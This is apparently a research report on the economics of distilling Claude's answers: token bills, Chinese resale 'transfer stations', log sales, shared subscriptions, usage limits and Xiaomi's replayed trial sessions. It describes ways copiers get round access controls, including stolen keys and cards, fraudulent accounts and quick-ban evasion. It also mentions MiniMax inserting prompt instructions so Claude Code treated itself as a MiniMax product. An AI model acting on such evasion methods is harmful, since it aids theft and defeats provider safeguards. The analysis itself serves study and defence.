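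The cost formula has no term for revenue, so the bills also leave out anything a copier earns by reselling Claude's answers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot passed Claude's answers off as those of its Kimi models. In one ten-day period Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way, and it kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Whatever the customers paid Moonshot would have covered part of the token bill, and a copier that resells answers at a profit makes money while collecting its training data.

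Not every exchange produced an answer worth training on. Most of Zhipu's exchanges over ten days in June went to cleaning up answers it had already collected. Lambert considers this typical of distillation, which often uses many tokens to get a few good ones. So the right figure to compare with a development budget is the bill for all the exchanges, not the price per usable example.

### Compared with the cost of development

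Such budgets are usually secret, but MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the filings to work out what the two companies spent on computing for research and development. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu estimate that only 22.6% of MiniMax's spending (about $32 million) and 12.3% of Z.ai's (about $27 million) went to the final training runs of models they released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, and a similarly small share went to final runs.

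MiniMax's exchanges from the February report would have cost between 0.6% and 2.8% of its yearly spending on research computing, or between 2% and 12% of its spending on final training runs alone. Zhipu's 17 days would have cost less than 0.5% of its spending on research computing. The shares of the companies' full research budgets are lower, because the spending figures leave out salaries and, for Zhipu, its own machines. The filings also predate most of the traffic, and both companies may well have spent more since.

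Denain and Wu's data doesn't include Alibaba, Moonshot or DeepSeek. For MiniMax, a smaller company, a campaign as large as Alibaba's would cost 6% of yearly spending on research computing at 6 cents an exchange. At 30 cents it would cost 32%, more than MiniMax spent on all its final training runs. A start-up would notice that expense, but one of China's largest technology companies could probably still manage it.

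DeepSeek's best-known cost figure is the $5.6 million it reported for training V3. The U.S. agencies call this misleading because it leaves out data obtained by distillation. At list price, though, the tokens might not have added much to the figure. DeepSeek would have had to buy 28 million exchanges at 20 cents each to double it, over 180 times as many as Anthropic reported in February. At DeepSeek's July pace, however, that would take only about a month. The agencies have a stronger point if they mean what it would have cost DeepSeek to produce data of that quality itself.

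Money may also be the wrong measure for a company that can't buy enough chips. Lambert argues that Chinese labs have more funding than they can spend on computing, because supply is short, and that querying an American model is one of the few ways left to get more computing. It's also much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. For such a lab, the next best way to get the capability could cost far more than any budget suggests, or be unavailable for a year or two, so the lab would be willing to pay more for Claude's answers.

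### How far prices would have to rise

The break-even multiplier depends on how much copying saves the company, which nobody outside the company knows. The saving is surely less than the whole research budget, because a copier still needs its own staff and training runs. As Lambert points out, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its successful attempts) takes a great deal of computing and has to use the model's own attempts, not another model's. Because the saving is unknown, the table gives multipliers for three possible savings. The low end of each range assumes 30 cents per exchange and the high end assumes 6 cents. Both assume zero fixed costs.

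| What copying saves | MiniMax (13 million exchanges) | Zhipu (3.4 million exchanges) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of yearly research computing | 4 to 18 | 21 to 106 |
| The cost of the year's final training runs | 8 to 41 | 26 to 130 |
| All of the year's research computing | 36 to 181 | 212 to 1,059 |

Zhipu's multipliers are so high partly because Anthropic's count for it covers only 17 days. At the same pace for a year, Zhipu would make 73 million exchanges and owe between $4.4 million and $22 million. If copying still saved it only a tenth of its research computing, its multiplier would be between 1 and 5. Fixed costs also lower the multipliers. Adding $4 million in fixed costs would reduce MiniMax's lowest multiplier from 3.6 to 2.6.

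The calculation for Alibaba has to start from a guess at how much copying saved it. If it saved $500 million, roughly what OpenAI spent on its final training runs in 2024, the multiplier would be between 11 and 55. If it saved $100 million, the multiplier would be between 2 and 11.

zeetwii makes two claims about all this. One is that a copier will pay any price for access. That can't be right, since every company has some bill at which developing the capability itself, or going without, is the better choice. The other is that no price would discourage copying without also costing the provider customers. Taken literally this is true of almost any price rise. But most of the multipliers in the table are also well above the severalfold increase that ordinary customers might tolerate, so zeetwii is right about most of these cases. The exceptions are copiers who need long agent sessions and gain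 little from each one. MiniMax might be one of them, at a multiplier of about 4, if copying saved it no more than a tenth of its research computing.

zeetwii tried only a doubling of the price and concluded that copying would still be worthwhile. There is some real evidence for that. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June, it cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.7. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports the White House's claim that Moonshot used Fable to create its Kimi K3 model, and the September advisory repeats it. If so, doubling the price per token didn't stop Moonshot. Fable is also a better model, however, so Moonshot was getting something extra for its money, and nobody has published how many exchanges it bought.

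The growth of the campaigns is further evidence that prices weren't limiting the labs behind them. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February and 80 times as many in two weeks of July. Moonshot's count rose nearly sevenfold. Opus 4.7 cost the same as Opus 4.6, so a price cut is unlikely to explain the increase. Better detection could explain part of it, but if the rest reflects real growth, both labs had been buying far less than they could afford.

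A copier facing higher prices could also buy fewer exchanges instead of giving up. Anthropic reports that distillation gave significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these labs collected. If Alibaba could have managed with a tenth of its 151 million exchanges, its bill would have been between $0.9 million and $4.5 million, and the multipliers above would be ten times as high. A moderate price rise would then mostly shrink the campaigns, perhaps without making the copies much worse.

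Making the answers less useful seems to have worked better in at least one case. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up after safeguards spoiled its results. Zhipu's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged their protections to be weaker. Fable's higher price would also favour such a switch, but Anthropic attributes it to the safeguards alone.

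An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that companies' technical defences won't deter the labs and that the government should use sanctions and trade blacklists. In the cost model, sanctions would work mainly by reducing what a copy is worth, since a blacklisted lab would have fewer places to sell it. Their effect wouldn't depend on the token price, which is an advantage if the copiers aren't paying it. According to Anthropic, the services that sell the labs access often open accounts with stolen cards or use API keys stolen from other customers.

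## The Chinese resale market for Claude access

The Chinese labs are only some of these services' customers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so students, professors, programmers and hobbyists there also buy it from resellers, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations". A transfer station passes each request to Anthropic through its own accounts, returns the answer and takes payment in yuan. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian's May 2026 investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that the usual price is about 1 yuan for usage that Anthropic would charge $1 for.

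Such a low price cuts a copier's token bill. Resellers can also keep the answers that pass through their servers and sell them as training data, in which case another customer has already paid for the tokens.

### What resellers charge

At about 7 yuan to the dollar, a price of 1 yuan per dollar of use is 14 cents, a discount of 86%. Qian gives a range of 70% to 90%, but some sellers offer larger discounts. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) ranked 49 resellers by median discount, and the ten cheapest were 94% to 98% below list price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. Lenhard converts this to 13 cents of use per dollar spent, but the figures give 0.13 yuan per dollar of use, or less than 2% of the list price. These are advertised prices from the cheapest sellers, collected by a security vendor, so a tenth of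 the list price is a safer estimate of what a buyer would normally pay.

Nobody has a good count of the sellers. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of one Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were resellers. A Korean column by 안 (2026), *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓*, repeats The Information's estimate of thousands to tens of thousands of resellers nationwide, a range so wide that it is little more than a guess.

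Demand seems to be strongest for new models. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 resale services, 40 of which took cryptocurrency, and found that payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose in the days after American companies released new models. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing such payments, says its data can't confirm the cause. If the pattern is real, discounted access is most in demand for the frontier models whose list prices have fallen least.

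### Why the tokens are cheap

Chinese developers call the business "one fish, three meals", meaning that a reseller earns money from the same customer in three ways. The reseller charges more for access than it paid, delivers less than the customer ordered, and sells the record of the conversation.

Resellers get much of their cheap access without stealing it. Qian lists free credits for new accounts, other people's unused quota, corporate and educational discounts, and flat-rate subscriptions shared by several users. The Chinese business report *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利* (华尔街见闻) adds that staff at large technology firms resell the cheap or unlimited tokens their employers give them.

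Other access is stolen. An account opened with a stolen card costs the reseller next to nothing, and the cardholder, the bank or Anthropic pays the bill. When a reseller uses a stolen API key, the company that owns the key pays. Anthropic describes criminals who used a stolen key for about three weeks, though to attack other organizations rather than to resell access. Lenhard also lists customers who use their tokens and then have the payment reversed. Qian could not verify how much of the supply is stolen, and Anthropic doesn't give a figure.

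Free credits alone can't have paid for a campaign as large as Alibaba's. On its busiest day, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. At 6 to 30 cents per exchange, the range used earlier, the average account used $51 to $255 of access that day, but a new account gets only $5 in free credit. Subscriptions, stolen payment details or real money must have covered the rest.

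A reseller can also cut its costs by answering a request for Claude Opus with a cheaper Claude model or a Chinese one and keeping the difference, or it can bill the customer for more tokens than they used.

Qian argues that these two sources of profit explain a moderate discount, but that resellers charging 10% or 5% of list price must also be selling logs. Several Chinese developers have said publicly that selling access only brings in customers and the profit comes from selling logs. However, 华尔街见闻 reports that resellers could make margins above 50% on access alone, which weakens Qian's argument. At that margin, a reseller charging 10% of list price would pay no more than 5% of list price for its supply and could profit without selling logs. The same report says that a price war in the crowded market has since cut profits and driven out small sellers. Resellers that sell logs can undercut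 those that don't, so log income has probably become more important.

### The trade in logged exchanges

A coding agent's log contains a real engineering problem, the surrounding code, the model's attempts and often some sign of whether the result worked. A lab would otherwise have to invent such problems or pay people to write them. In May, Qian found developers who claimed that resellers sold these logs. Qian also found several public data sets of Claude's reasoning whose makers didn't say where the answers had come from. But Qian marked as unverified whether resellers systematically collected and sold logs, and who bought them.

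In its September report, Anthropic named one buyer, SenseTime, and said the transcripts it bought came from applications and routing services that had logged their users' exchanges. 안, who discloses a business relationship with MiniMax, treats this as the evidence that Qian lacked. If Anthropic is right, the trade exists, but Anthropic published neither prices nor volumes, so the report doesn't show whether log sales bring in enough to pay for the discounts.

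MiniMax appears to have gone further and become a reseller. According to Anthropic, it set up a resale service through a shell company that doesn't disclose its owner. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to harvest training data. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, since a reseller interested only in profit might also stock only the models its customers can't buy elsewhere.

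### Copying at a tenth of the list price

In the cost model, a resale discount lowers d, the fraction of the list price that the copier pays. The table compares four ways for the hypothetical copier to get its 1.33 million exchanges, which would cost $120,000 at list price. The 1% price for logs and the 5% supply cost are assumptions, and the last row leaves out the cost of running the resale service.

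| How the copier gets the exchanges | Token bill | Total cost | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys directly at half the list price | $60,000 | $500,000 | 76 |
| Buys from a reseller at 10% of list | $12,000 | $452,000 | 380 |
| Buys a reseller's logs at 1% of list | $1,200 | $441,200 | 3,800 |
| Runs the reseller, paying 5% of list for supply and charging users 10% | −$6,000 | $434,000 | None |

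Resellers could sell logs very cheaply because the users have already paid for the tokens and copying a file costs almost nothing. A reseller gains from selling them at any positive price and can sell the same logs to several labs. Scarcity could still keep the price up, especially for long records of difficult work.

A copier that runs its own resale service earns money while collecting training data. Its users pay $12,000 for answers that cost it $6,000, and it keeps all the logs. The multiplier then has no meaning, because the copier has no net token bill for a price rise to increase.

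These savings matter little to the hypothetical copier, whose tokens were never more than an eighth of its costs, but they matter more where a price rise looked most likely to work. If MiniMax's copying saved it a tenth of a year's research computing, prices would have to rise about 4-fold from list price, or 36-fold from a tenth of list price, to make the February campaign unprofitable. If the hypothetical copier needed a whole agent session in place of every exchange, its multiplier would be 8.4 instead of 1.7. Alibaba's bill for May to July would fall from $9–45 million at list price to $0.9–4.5 million.

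Nobody has published what the labs paid. A buyer of Alibaba's size might get a better rate than a student, or it might pay extra for a reliable supply of the genuine model.

### Who gains when the list price rises

All these multipliers are valid only if resellers change their prices in proportion to Anthropic's. Resale prices may not follow that pattern, because they depend on each reseller's supply costs and its rivals' prices.

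Suppose a reseller uses shared subscriptions to get tokens for 5 cents that would cost $1 at the API list price, and sells them for 10 cents. If Anthropic doubles its API price but leaves the subscription price and limits unchanged, the tokens list for $2 but still cost the reseller 5 cents. If the reseller keeps charging 10% of list, it collects 20 cents and its profit triples, from 5 cents to 15. The copier pays twice as much, but the extra money goes to the reseller, and the higher profit attracts more resellers. If competition instead holds the resale price at 10 cents, the copier pays the same as before. For this kind of supply, raising the API price is at best a weak deterrent, and it can help finance the market that serves copiers.

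A higher token price also doesn't limit what resellers can get from a stolen API key with no spending cap, since the key's owner pays whatever the tokens cost. Free credits and stolen cards with a credit limit are worth a fixed number of dollars, so doubling the token price halves the tokens they can buy. A price rise would therefore reduce some of the supply, though resellers could switch to sources it doesn't affect.

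Higher official prices could also send more customers to resellers, giving them more logs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 187 academic papers that relied on resale services, and lists high official prices among the reasons for using them, along with payment barriers and regional restrictions.

### Adulterated answers

When resellers cheat their customers, they also cheat anyone buying access to copy a model, which helps the provider. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, compared resold models with the official ones. Qian writes that they audited 17 services, but they identified 17 and tested only three, checking eight models at each. Of these 24 combinations, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from the way it answers a set of questions. The models came from OpenAI, Google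 and DeepSeek, so the audit provides no direct evidence about resold Claude.

Qian's main example of model swapping is Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% through Google's official service to 37% through the resellers. But the model passed the fingerprint test at all three services, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers supplied the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. Even the real model would then be of little use to a copier, because its answers would contain little or no reasoning to imitate.

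Newer tests do cover Claude. For *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 resellers and compared the answers with official ones. Accuracy differed for at least one model at seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap that large between the two groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time. At the two worst services, Opus 5 got about 41% of the questions right, compared with at least 99% through Anthropic. All 20 resellers had English websites and accepted cards or PayPal, so the Chinese market could be better or worse. Paying more may not help much there, because price didn't predict how much accuracy a resold model lost in the CISPA audit.

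Five of the 20 resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at only one of the five, where the customer paid for the extra tokens. The hypothetical copier pays 0.9 cents per exchange at a tenth of the list price. Another 60,000 input tokens at the same discount would raise that to 3.9 cents, close to the 4.5 cents it pays when buying directly at half price.

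Fake answers lower the yield if the copier can spot them. If half of the reseller's answers came from a weaker model, the copier would need twice as many exchanges and its bill would rise from $12,000 to $24,000, still well under the $60,000 for buying directly. With honest billing, the reseller remains cheaper as long as more than a fifth of its answers are genuine. But with 60,000 surplus tokens per exchange and half the answers fake, each genuine answer would cost 7.8 cents, and buying directly would be cheaper.

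Fake answers are harder to spot when they are mixed with genuine ones, a practice that *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, 125 graded answers revealed the substitution 94% of the time when Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, replaced a tenth of Opus 5's answers. The detection rate was only 54% when OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna replaced a quarter of them. Both figures are optimistic, because Wu and colleagues picked questions that these substitutes tended to get wrong. Resellers also change their behaviour. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 results had changed. A lab can afford to keep testing, but it may still train on some answers from a weaker model, which would make the copy less valuable as well as more expensive.

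A lab that buys logs is worse off because it can't send test questions to a conversation that is already over, and it has to take whatever the reseller's customers asked. One operator who reached Claude through Chinese resellers used it to run fake dating-app profiles, which sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. Logs like these would teach a coding model very little. Claude now summarizes its reasoning before it answers, so recent logs also leave out much of what copiers want most. If Anthropic is right about the purpose of MiniMax's own resale service, that service at least avoids false labels, since a lab that routes the requests itself knows which model wrote each answer.

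## Free tiers, flat-rate subscriptions and their usage limits

Resellers can undercut the API price partly because providers themselves offer free access and flat-rate monthly subscriptions, which can work out at a twentieth of the API price. A copier who subscribes directly gets this discount without the risk of a reseller's fake answers. Neither free accounts nor subscriptions charge per token, so providers have to rely on usage limits rather than price to restrict copying.

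### Why providers give access away

Anthropic's plans for individuals range from free to $200 a month. Anyone in a supported location can use a free version of Claude after signing up with an email address, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*. The Pro plan costs $20 a month, or $17 if the customer pays for a year, and includes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Max plan costs $100 a month and the Ultra plan $200. Since October 7, both have also included monthly API credits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its own coding agent, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

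Providers use free tiers and flat-rate subscriptions to find customers who will later pay more. Migdal (2026), in *Claude Code pricing*, describes Anthropic's flat-rate plans as a subsidy that lets people get good at working with agents, so that their employers later adopt agents on a larger scale. Large companies pay by the token, and Migdal cites estimates that subscriptions bring in only 5% to 15% of Anthropic's revenue. Discounts for students and start-ups serve the same purpose. Providers may also get training data. Anthropic, for example, can train on consumers' conversations with their consent.

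A flat fee works as long as most customers use much less than it allows. A person might send a few hundred prompts a day at most, while a coding agent can make thousands of requests. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* argues that agents invalidated the assumption behind flat fees for businesses. Anthropic began replacing those fees with metered billing in May 2026, though individuals can still buy flat-rate plans.

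On a free tier or subscription, each additional token costs nothing until the account reaches its limit. After that, the customer must wait or, on some plans, pay roughly API prices. A credit also makes additional tokens free until it runs out. A copier who wants more tokens on any of these terms has to open another account, so the effective price per token is the cost of an account divided by the number of tokens it provides.

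Free credits keep this price low only if accounts are very cheap to open. The hypothetical copier needs exchanges that would cost $120,000 at list price, so it would have to use up the $5 credit on 24,000 new API accounts. A reseller charging 10% of list price would sell $5 of use for 50 cents, so opening accounts for their credit saves money only if each costs less than 50 cents, including the phone number. The February campaigns involved about as many fraudulent accounts, so opening that many is feasible, but free credit would have covered at most an eighth of their usage.

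Special programs are probably worth more to a copier. In February, Anthropic said that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through educational accounts, security research programs and start-up organizations, and that it had strengthened verification for all three. It didn't say how much access copiers got this way. These programs are hard to protect because they exist to admit people with little money and no record as customers, and a fake student or founder looks much like a real one. Stricter checks would also turn away some real applicants.

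### What $200 a month buys

Several subscribers have worked out what their use would have cost through the API. Applied Cartography's *ccusage* reports $2,422.13 of use in 30 days on a single $200 Claude plan, as estimated by a tool of the same name. The developer Simon Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, reported $1,199.79 of Claude Code use and $980.37 of Codex use in 30 days, on two $100 plans.

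These users may not have reached the limits. Dobrushskiy's *What a Claude Max weekly limit is actually worth (in API dollars)* estimates the value of a full allowance by comparing the API price of 80 automated coding tasks with the share of the weekly limit they used. At API prices, the weekly limit was worth about $523 on the $100 plan and $1,100 on the $200 plan. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports higher figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which bought every Anthropic and OpenAI subscription.

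| Measurement | Monthly fee | Same use at API prices | Fee as a share of API price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison's use of Codex | $100 | $980 | 10% |
| Willison's use of Claude | $100 | $1,200 | 8% |
| Applied Cartography's use of Claude | $200 | $2,422 | 8% |
| Migdal's use of Claude, July 2026 | $200 | $2,986 | 7% |
| Full Claude allowance for four weeks (Dobrushskiy) | $200 | $4,400 | 4.5% |
| Full Claude allowance (SemiAnalysis) | $200 | $8,000 | 2.5% |
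| Full ChatGPT allowance (SemiAnalysis) | $200 | $14,000 | 1.4% |

The two estimates of the full Claude allowance are closer than they look. Migdal dates the SemiAnalysis test to June 2026, when a promotion had raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. If Dobrushskiy measured the ordinary limits, the same increase would raise the $4,400 estimate to $6,600.

The table doesn't show what providers lose on heavy users, because serving a token probably costs them less than the API price. These users are also not typical. In *AI coding agent subscription ROI*, Anand logged nine months of use on a $20 Claude plan and a $20 ChatGPT plan. The Claude plan provided an average of about $36 of use a month at API prices, though in three months the API would have been cheaper. The ChatGPT plan provided about $410 a month.

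All these measurements come from coding agents. Migdal found that 82% of the API price of such use came from storing and rereading text. In one 24-hour project that would have cost $180.91 at API prices, the main agent's output accounted for $17.77. A copier who wants to imitate an agent would use a subscription in much the same way and get a similar discount. For a copier who asks short questions and keeps the long answers, the discount could be larger or smaller, depending on how the limits count stored text.

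If the hypothetical copier gets Dobrushskiy's $4,400 of use from each $200 plan, it needs 28 plans for a month. These cost $5,600, compared with $12,000 from a reseller and $60,000 through the API at half price. The break-even multiplier of 814 applies to the subscription fee instead of the API price, so Anthropic would have to charge about $163,000 a month for each plan.

Tighter limits wouldn't make copying expensive either. If Anthropic halved the allowance, the copier would need 55 plans, costing $11,000. But limits do make it harder to copy quickly without being noticed. To finish in a week at the original allowance, the copier would need 110 plans, and Anthropic might notice any of the extra accounts.

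Migdal reported in August that Max subscribers could use up to half their weekly limit on Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and Anthropic still sets a separate weekly limit for it. If that limit is still half, a copier who wants only Fable's answers pays about 9% of list price instead of 4.5%.

### Shared subscriptions

According to the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese AI companies have used this gap to save money on their distillation campaigns by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The agencies don't say how many subscriptions were involved or how much the companies saved, but sharing would clearly save money. The developer of *ccusage* used only about 55% of what Dobrushskiy thinks a $200 plan allows, so a second user could use the rest at no extra charge.

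Some of this sharing may have been for ordinary work. The advisory also says that MiniMax used Claude Code to develop its own software, and that it inserted instructions into prompts to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product. A company can save the logs of such work and train on them later, so it gets the training data at no extra cost.

Anthropic hasn't said what kind of accounts Alibaba's campaign used, but the numbers are consistent with premium subscriptions. Dobrushskiy's weekly figure comes to $157 of use a day, or $236 with the promotion. Both are within the range of $51 to $255 for the average account on the campaign's busiest day. If Alibaba had bought everything this way, at $6,600 of use for each $200, its three months would have cost between $0.3 million and $1.4 million instead of $9 million to $45 million.

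Quick bans can take away much of the saving. If Anthropic closes a $200 account after a week, the copier has received at most $1,100 of use at list prices, so it has paid at least 18% of list price instead of 4.5%. If the account lasts a day and the copier has used it at an even pace, it has received $157 of use, less than the fee. The saving therefore depends on how fast a new account can use its allowance. Bans do less to a copier who paid with a stolen card, since it did not pay the fee with its own money.

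The agencies advise AI companies to find such accounts by comparing each subscription's price with its use and by looking for new accounts that run at maximum from the start. Anthropic says on its *Legal and compliance* page that its advertised limits assume ordinary, individual use, which gives it grounds to act against an account that a whole team is running. But some legitimate customers behave the same way. Migdal advises companies whose staff hit the limits to buy more subscriptions before paying by the token. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) mentions a user who pays $800 a month for a set of top-tier Claude accounts and estimates their use at $12,000.

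### How Anthropic's limits changed

In July 2025, Anthropic emailed subscribers that weekly limits would begin on August 28, alongside existing limits that reset every five hours. In the email, which tankenmate (2025) posted, Anthropic blamed account sharing, reselling and people who ran Claude around the clock. It expected the limits to affect less than 5% of subscribers. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that one user on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands" in model usage. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reports that many developers thought the company was punishing them for what a few people had done.

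In 2026 Anthropic tried several times to make heavy users pay more. On April 4 it stopped letting Pro and Max subscribers use their plans with outside agent software such as the open-source framework OpenClaw. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users' costs would rise as much as 50-fold, and that OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* gives the example of its author's own assistant, which had run on a Max plan and would now cost $25 to $50 a day.

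The policy lasted a little over two months. In mid-May, Anthropic said subscribers could use outside tools again, but only with a separate monthly credit. Axios found many replies to the announcement from people who complained or said they were switching to Codex. On June 15, Anthropic paused the credit plan, and the use of outside tools continued to count toward ordinary subscription limits.

Two other attempts ended even sooner. Willison (2026) reports in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* that Anthropic's pricing page showed Claude Code as unavailable on the $20 plan on April 22, and that Anthropic reversed the change the same day. According to paddo, Anthropic began metering subscribers' use of Fable 5 in July and stopped within two weeks.

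Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company was doubling Claude Code's five-hour usage limits and no longer reducing them at peak hours. It attributed both changes to new computing capacity, including a SpaceX data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) dates the announcement to May 6.

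A week later, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% until July 13. It then extended the increase four times, to July 19, August 19, August 31 and finally September 13. *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the August 19 date. When Anthropic announced the August 31 date, it said that it hoped to make the increase permanent but that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*).

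In the end Anthropic kept half of the increase. On August 29 it announced that from September 14 weekly limits would be permanently 25% above the old standard, which it said was 17% below the then-current level. Both figures are correct, because a drop from 150% to 125% of the old standard is a cut of one sixth. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) had to read the announcement several times to see that it was bad news. Commenters on the forum Hacker News called the announcement a lie, but paddo disputes this because the second post in Anthropic's thread stated the cut.

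The latest change favors established customers over new ones. At the end of October, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan, which it renamed from Max 20x to Ultra. 凤凰网's *Anthropic取消Claude Ultra已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026) reports that verification uses account and payment history, that new accounts keep the five-hour limit until they are verified, and that the weekly limit stays at ten times Pro's. A day earlier, OpenAI doubled the allowances on several of its plans, according to 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026).

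### How long a limit can last against competitors

Anthropic has kept the weekly limit for 15 months, but most of its attempts to tighten the terms for everyone have not lasted. It dropped the ban on outside tools after about ten weeks, the metering of Fable 5 within two weeks and the change to the $20 plan within a day, and it never introduced the separate credit for outside tools. The September cut is the exception, but it still left customers with more than they were entitled to before May.

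Competition probably explains part of this. OpenAI offered free use of Codex just as Anthropic's customers were complaining, and switching is easy for people who already pay for both. paddo argues that metering Fable 5 led professionals to hold three or four subscriptions at once. When one provider tightens its limits, they move work to a rival without cancelling a plan.

Computing capacity also explains part of the changes in limits. Anthropic raised its limits when it got more processors and reduced them after warning of a shortage. It can't have designed a verification system in the day after OpenAI's announcement, so the October change was not simply a response to that announcement. This history isn't enough to separate the effects of capacity and competition, but both lead a provider to loosen its limits when computing is plentiful, regardless of what copiers are doing.

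Limits that apply mainly to new accounts should stay in place longer than others, because established customers have no reason to object to them. For example, the five-hour limit on unverified accounts slows how fast a copier can use up a new account, so the copier loses more unused allowance if Anthropic closes the account early. A patient copier could get around the limit by paying for an account until it passes verification. The copier could then use a week's allowance in one burst, though the weekly total would be the same.

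### Xiaomi's free trial

A copier can also offer free access to its own model to collect requests that it then sends to a competitor's. Xiaomi offered a free trial of its model MiMo-V2-Pro and later extended it. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved users' full requests along with its model's responses, replayed the sessions through Claude, and kept the results as training data. Anthropic counted 400,000 exchanges from this replaying over 20 days, across more than 1,500 accounts.

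The trial gave Xiaomi the kind of realistic prompts that make resellers' logs valuable. The sessions covered real work in at least a dozen languages, and many came from developers using coding agents such as OpenClaw. Anthropic says Xiaomi also had Claude reconstruct the software environments the developers had been working in, so the sessions could provide practice tasks as well as answers to imitate.

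In the cost model, the expense of collecting prompts is part of the fixed costs, F. Xiaomi paid for the computing that its free users consumed, but the trial gave it publicity for its model as well as prompts. The trial did not lower the price of Claude's answers, which didn't depend on how Xiaomi obtained the prompts.

Anthropic says that Xiaomi "may have" run the trial to collect material for distillation. Its evidence is that most of the replaying began just as the trial was ending. This timing is consistent with a plan to collect sessions first and replay them afterwards, but it is equally consistent with Xiaomi launching the trial to attract users and only later realizing what it could do with the logs.

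Xiaomi's traffic was also light, at about 13 exchanges per account per day, compared with roughly 850 on Alibaba's busiest day. At that volume, a usage limit would rarely have stopped an account. Because the prompts were real developers' questions, a detector that looks for repetitive or artificial prompts would also have found little.

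## Open-weight models as an alternative to copying

A developer that wants a stronger model's answers as training data can get them from an open-weight model instead of Claude, usually without breaking any terms of service. Open-weight models lower A, the cost of getting a capability without copying. They also limit what a provider can charge, because its customers can switch to them.

### How Thinking Machines trained Inkling

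In July 2026 the American start-up Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company had used data from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model made by Moonshot, in the final phase of training. Thinking Machines confirms on its website that it used this data, but describes doing so well before the end of training. The company first trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then did an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers, on synthetic data from open-weight models including Kimi K2.5. Most of the computing after that went to reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks and learned from its scores.

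Thinking Machines published results for Inkling and its teacher model, Kimi, on 15 tests of reasoning, agent work, factual knowledge and chat. Inkling scored higher on 13 of them, so starting from Kimi's answers did not limit it to Kimi's level of performance.

Thinking Machines hasn't said how many answers it used. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, into another model. The table gives the price of that many output tokens from several models, excluding input costs.

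| Model | Weights | Output price per million tokens | Cost of 4 billion output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $40 | $160,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | $20 | $80,000 |
| Kimi K3 (July price) | Open | $15 | $60,000 |
| GLM-5.2 (July price) | Open | $4.40 | $17,600 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, from DeepSeek at peak hours | Open | $3.96 | $15,840 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April version on OpenRouter | Open | $1.51 | $6,000 |
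| DeepSeek V4-Flash on OpenRouter | Open | $0.27 | $1,080 |

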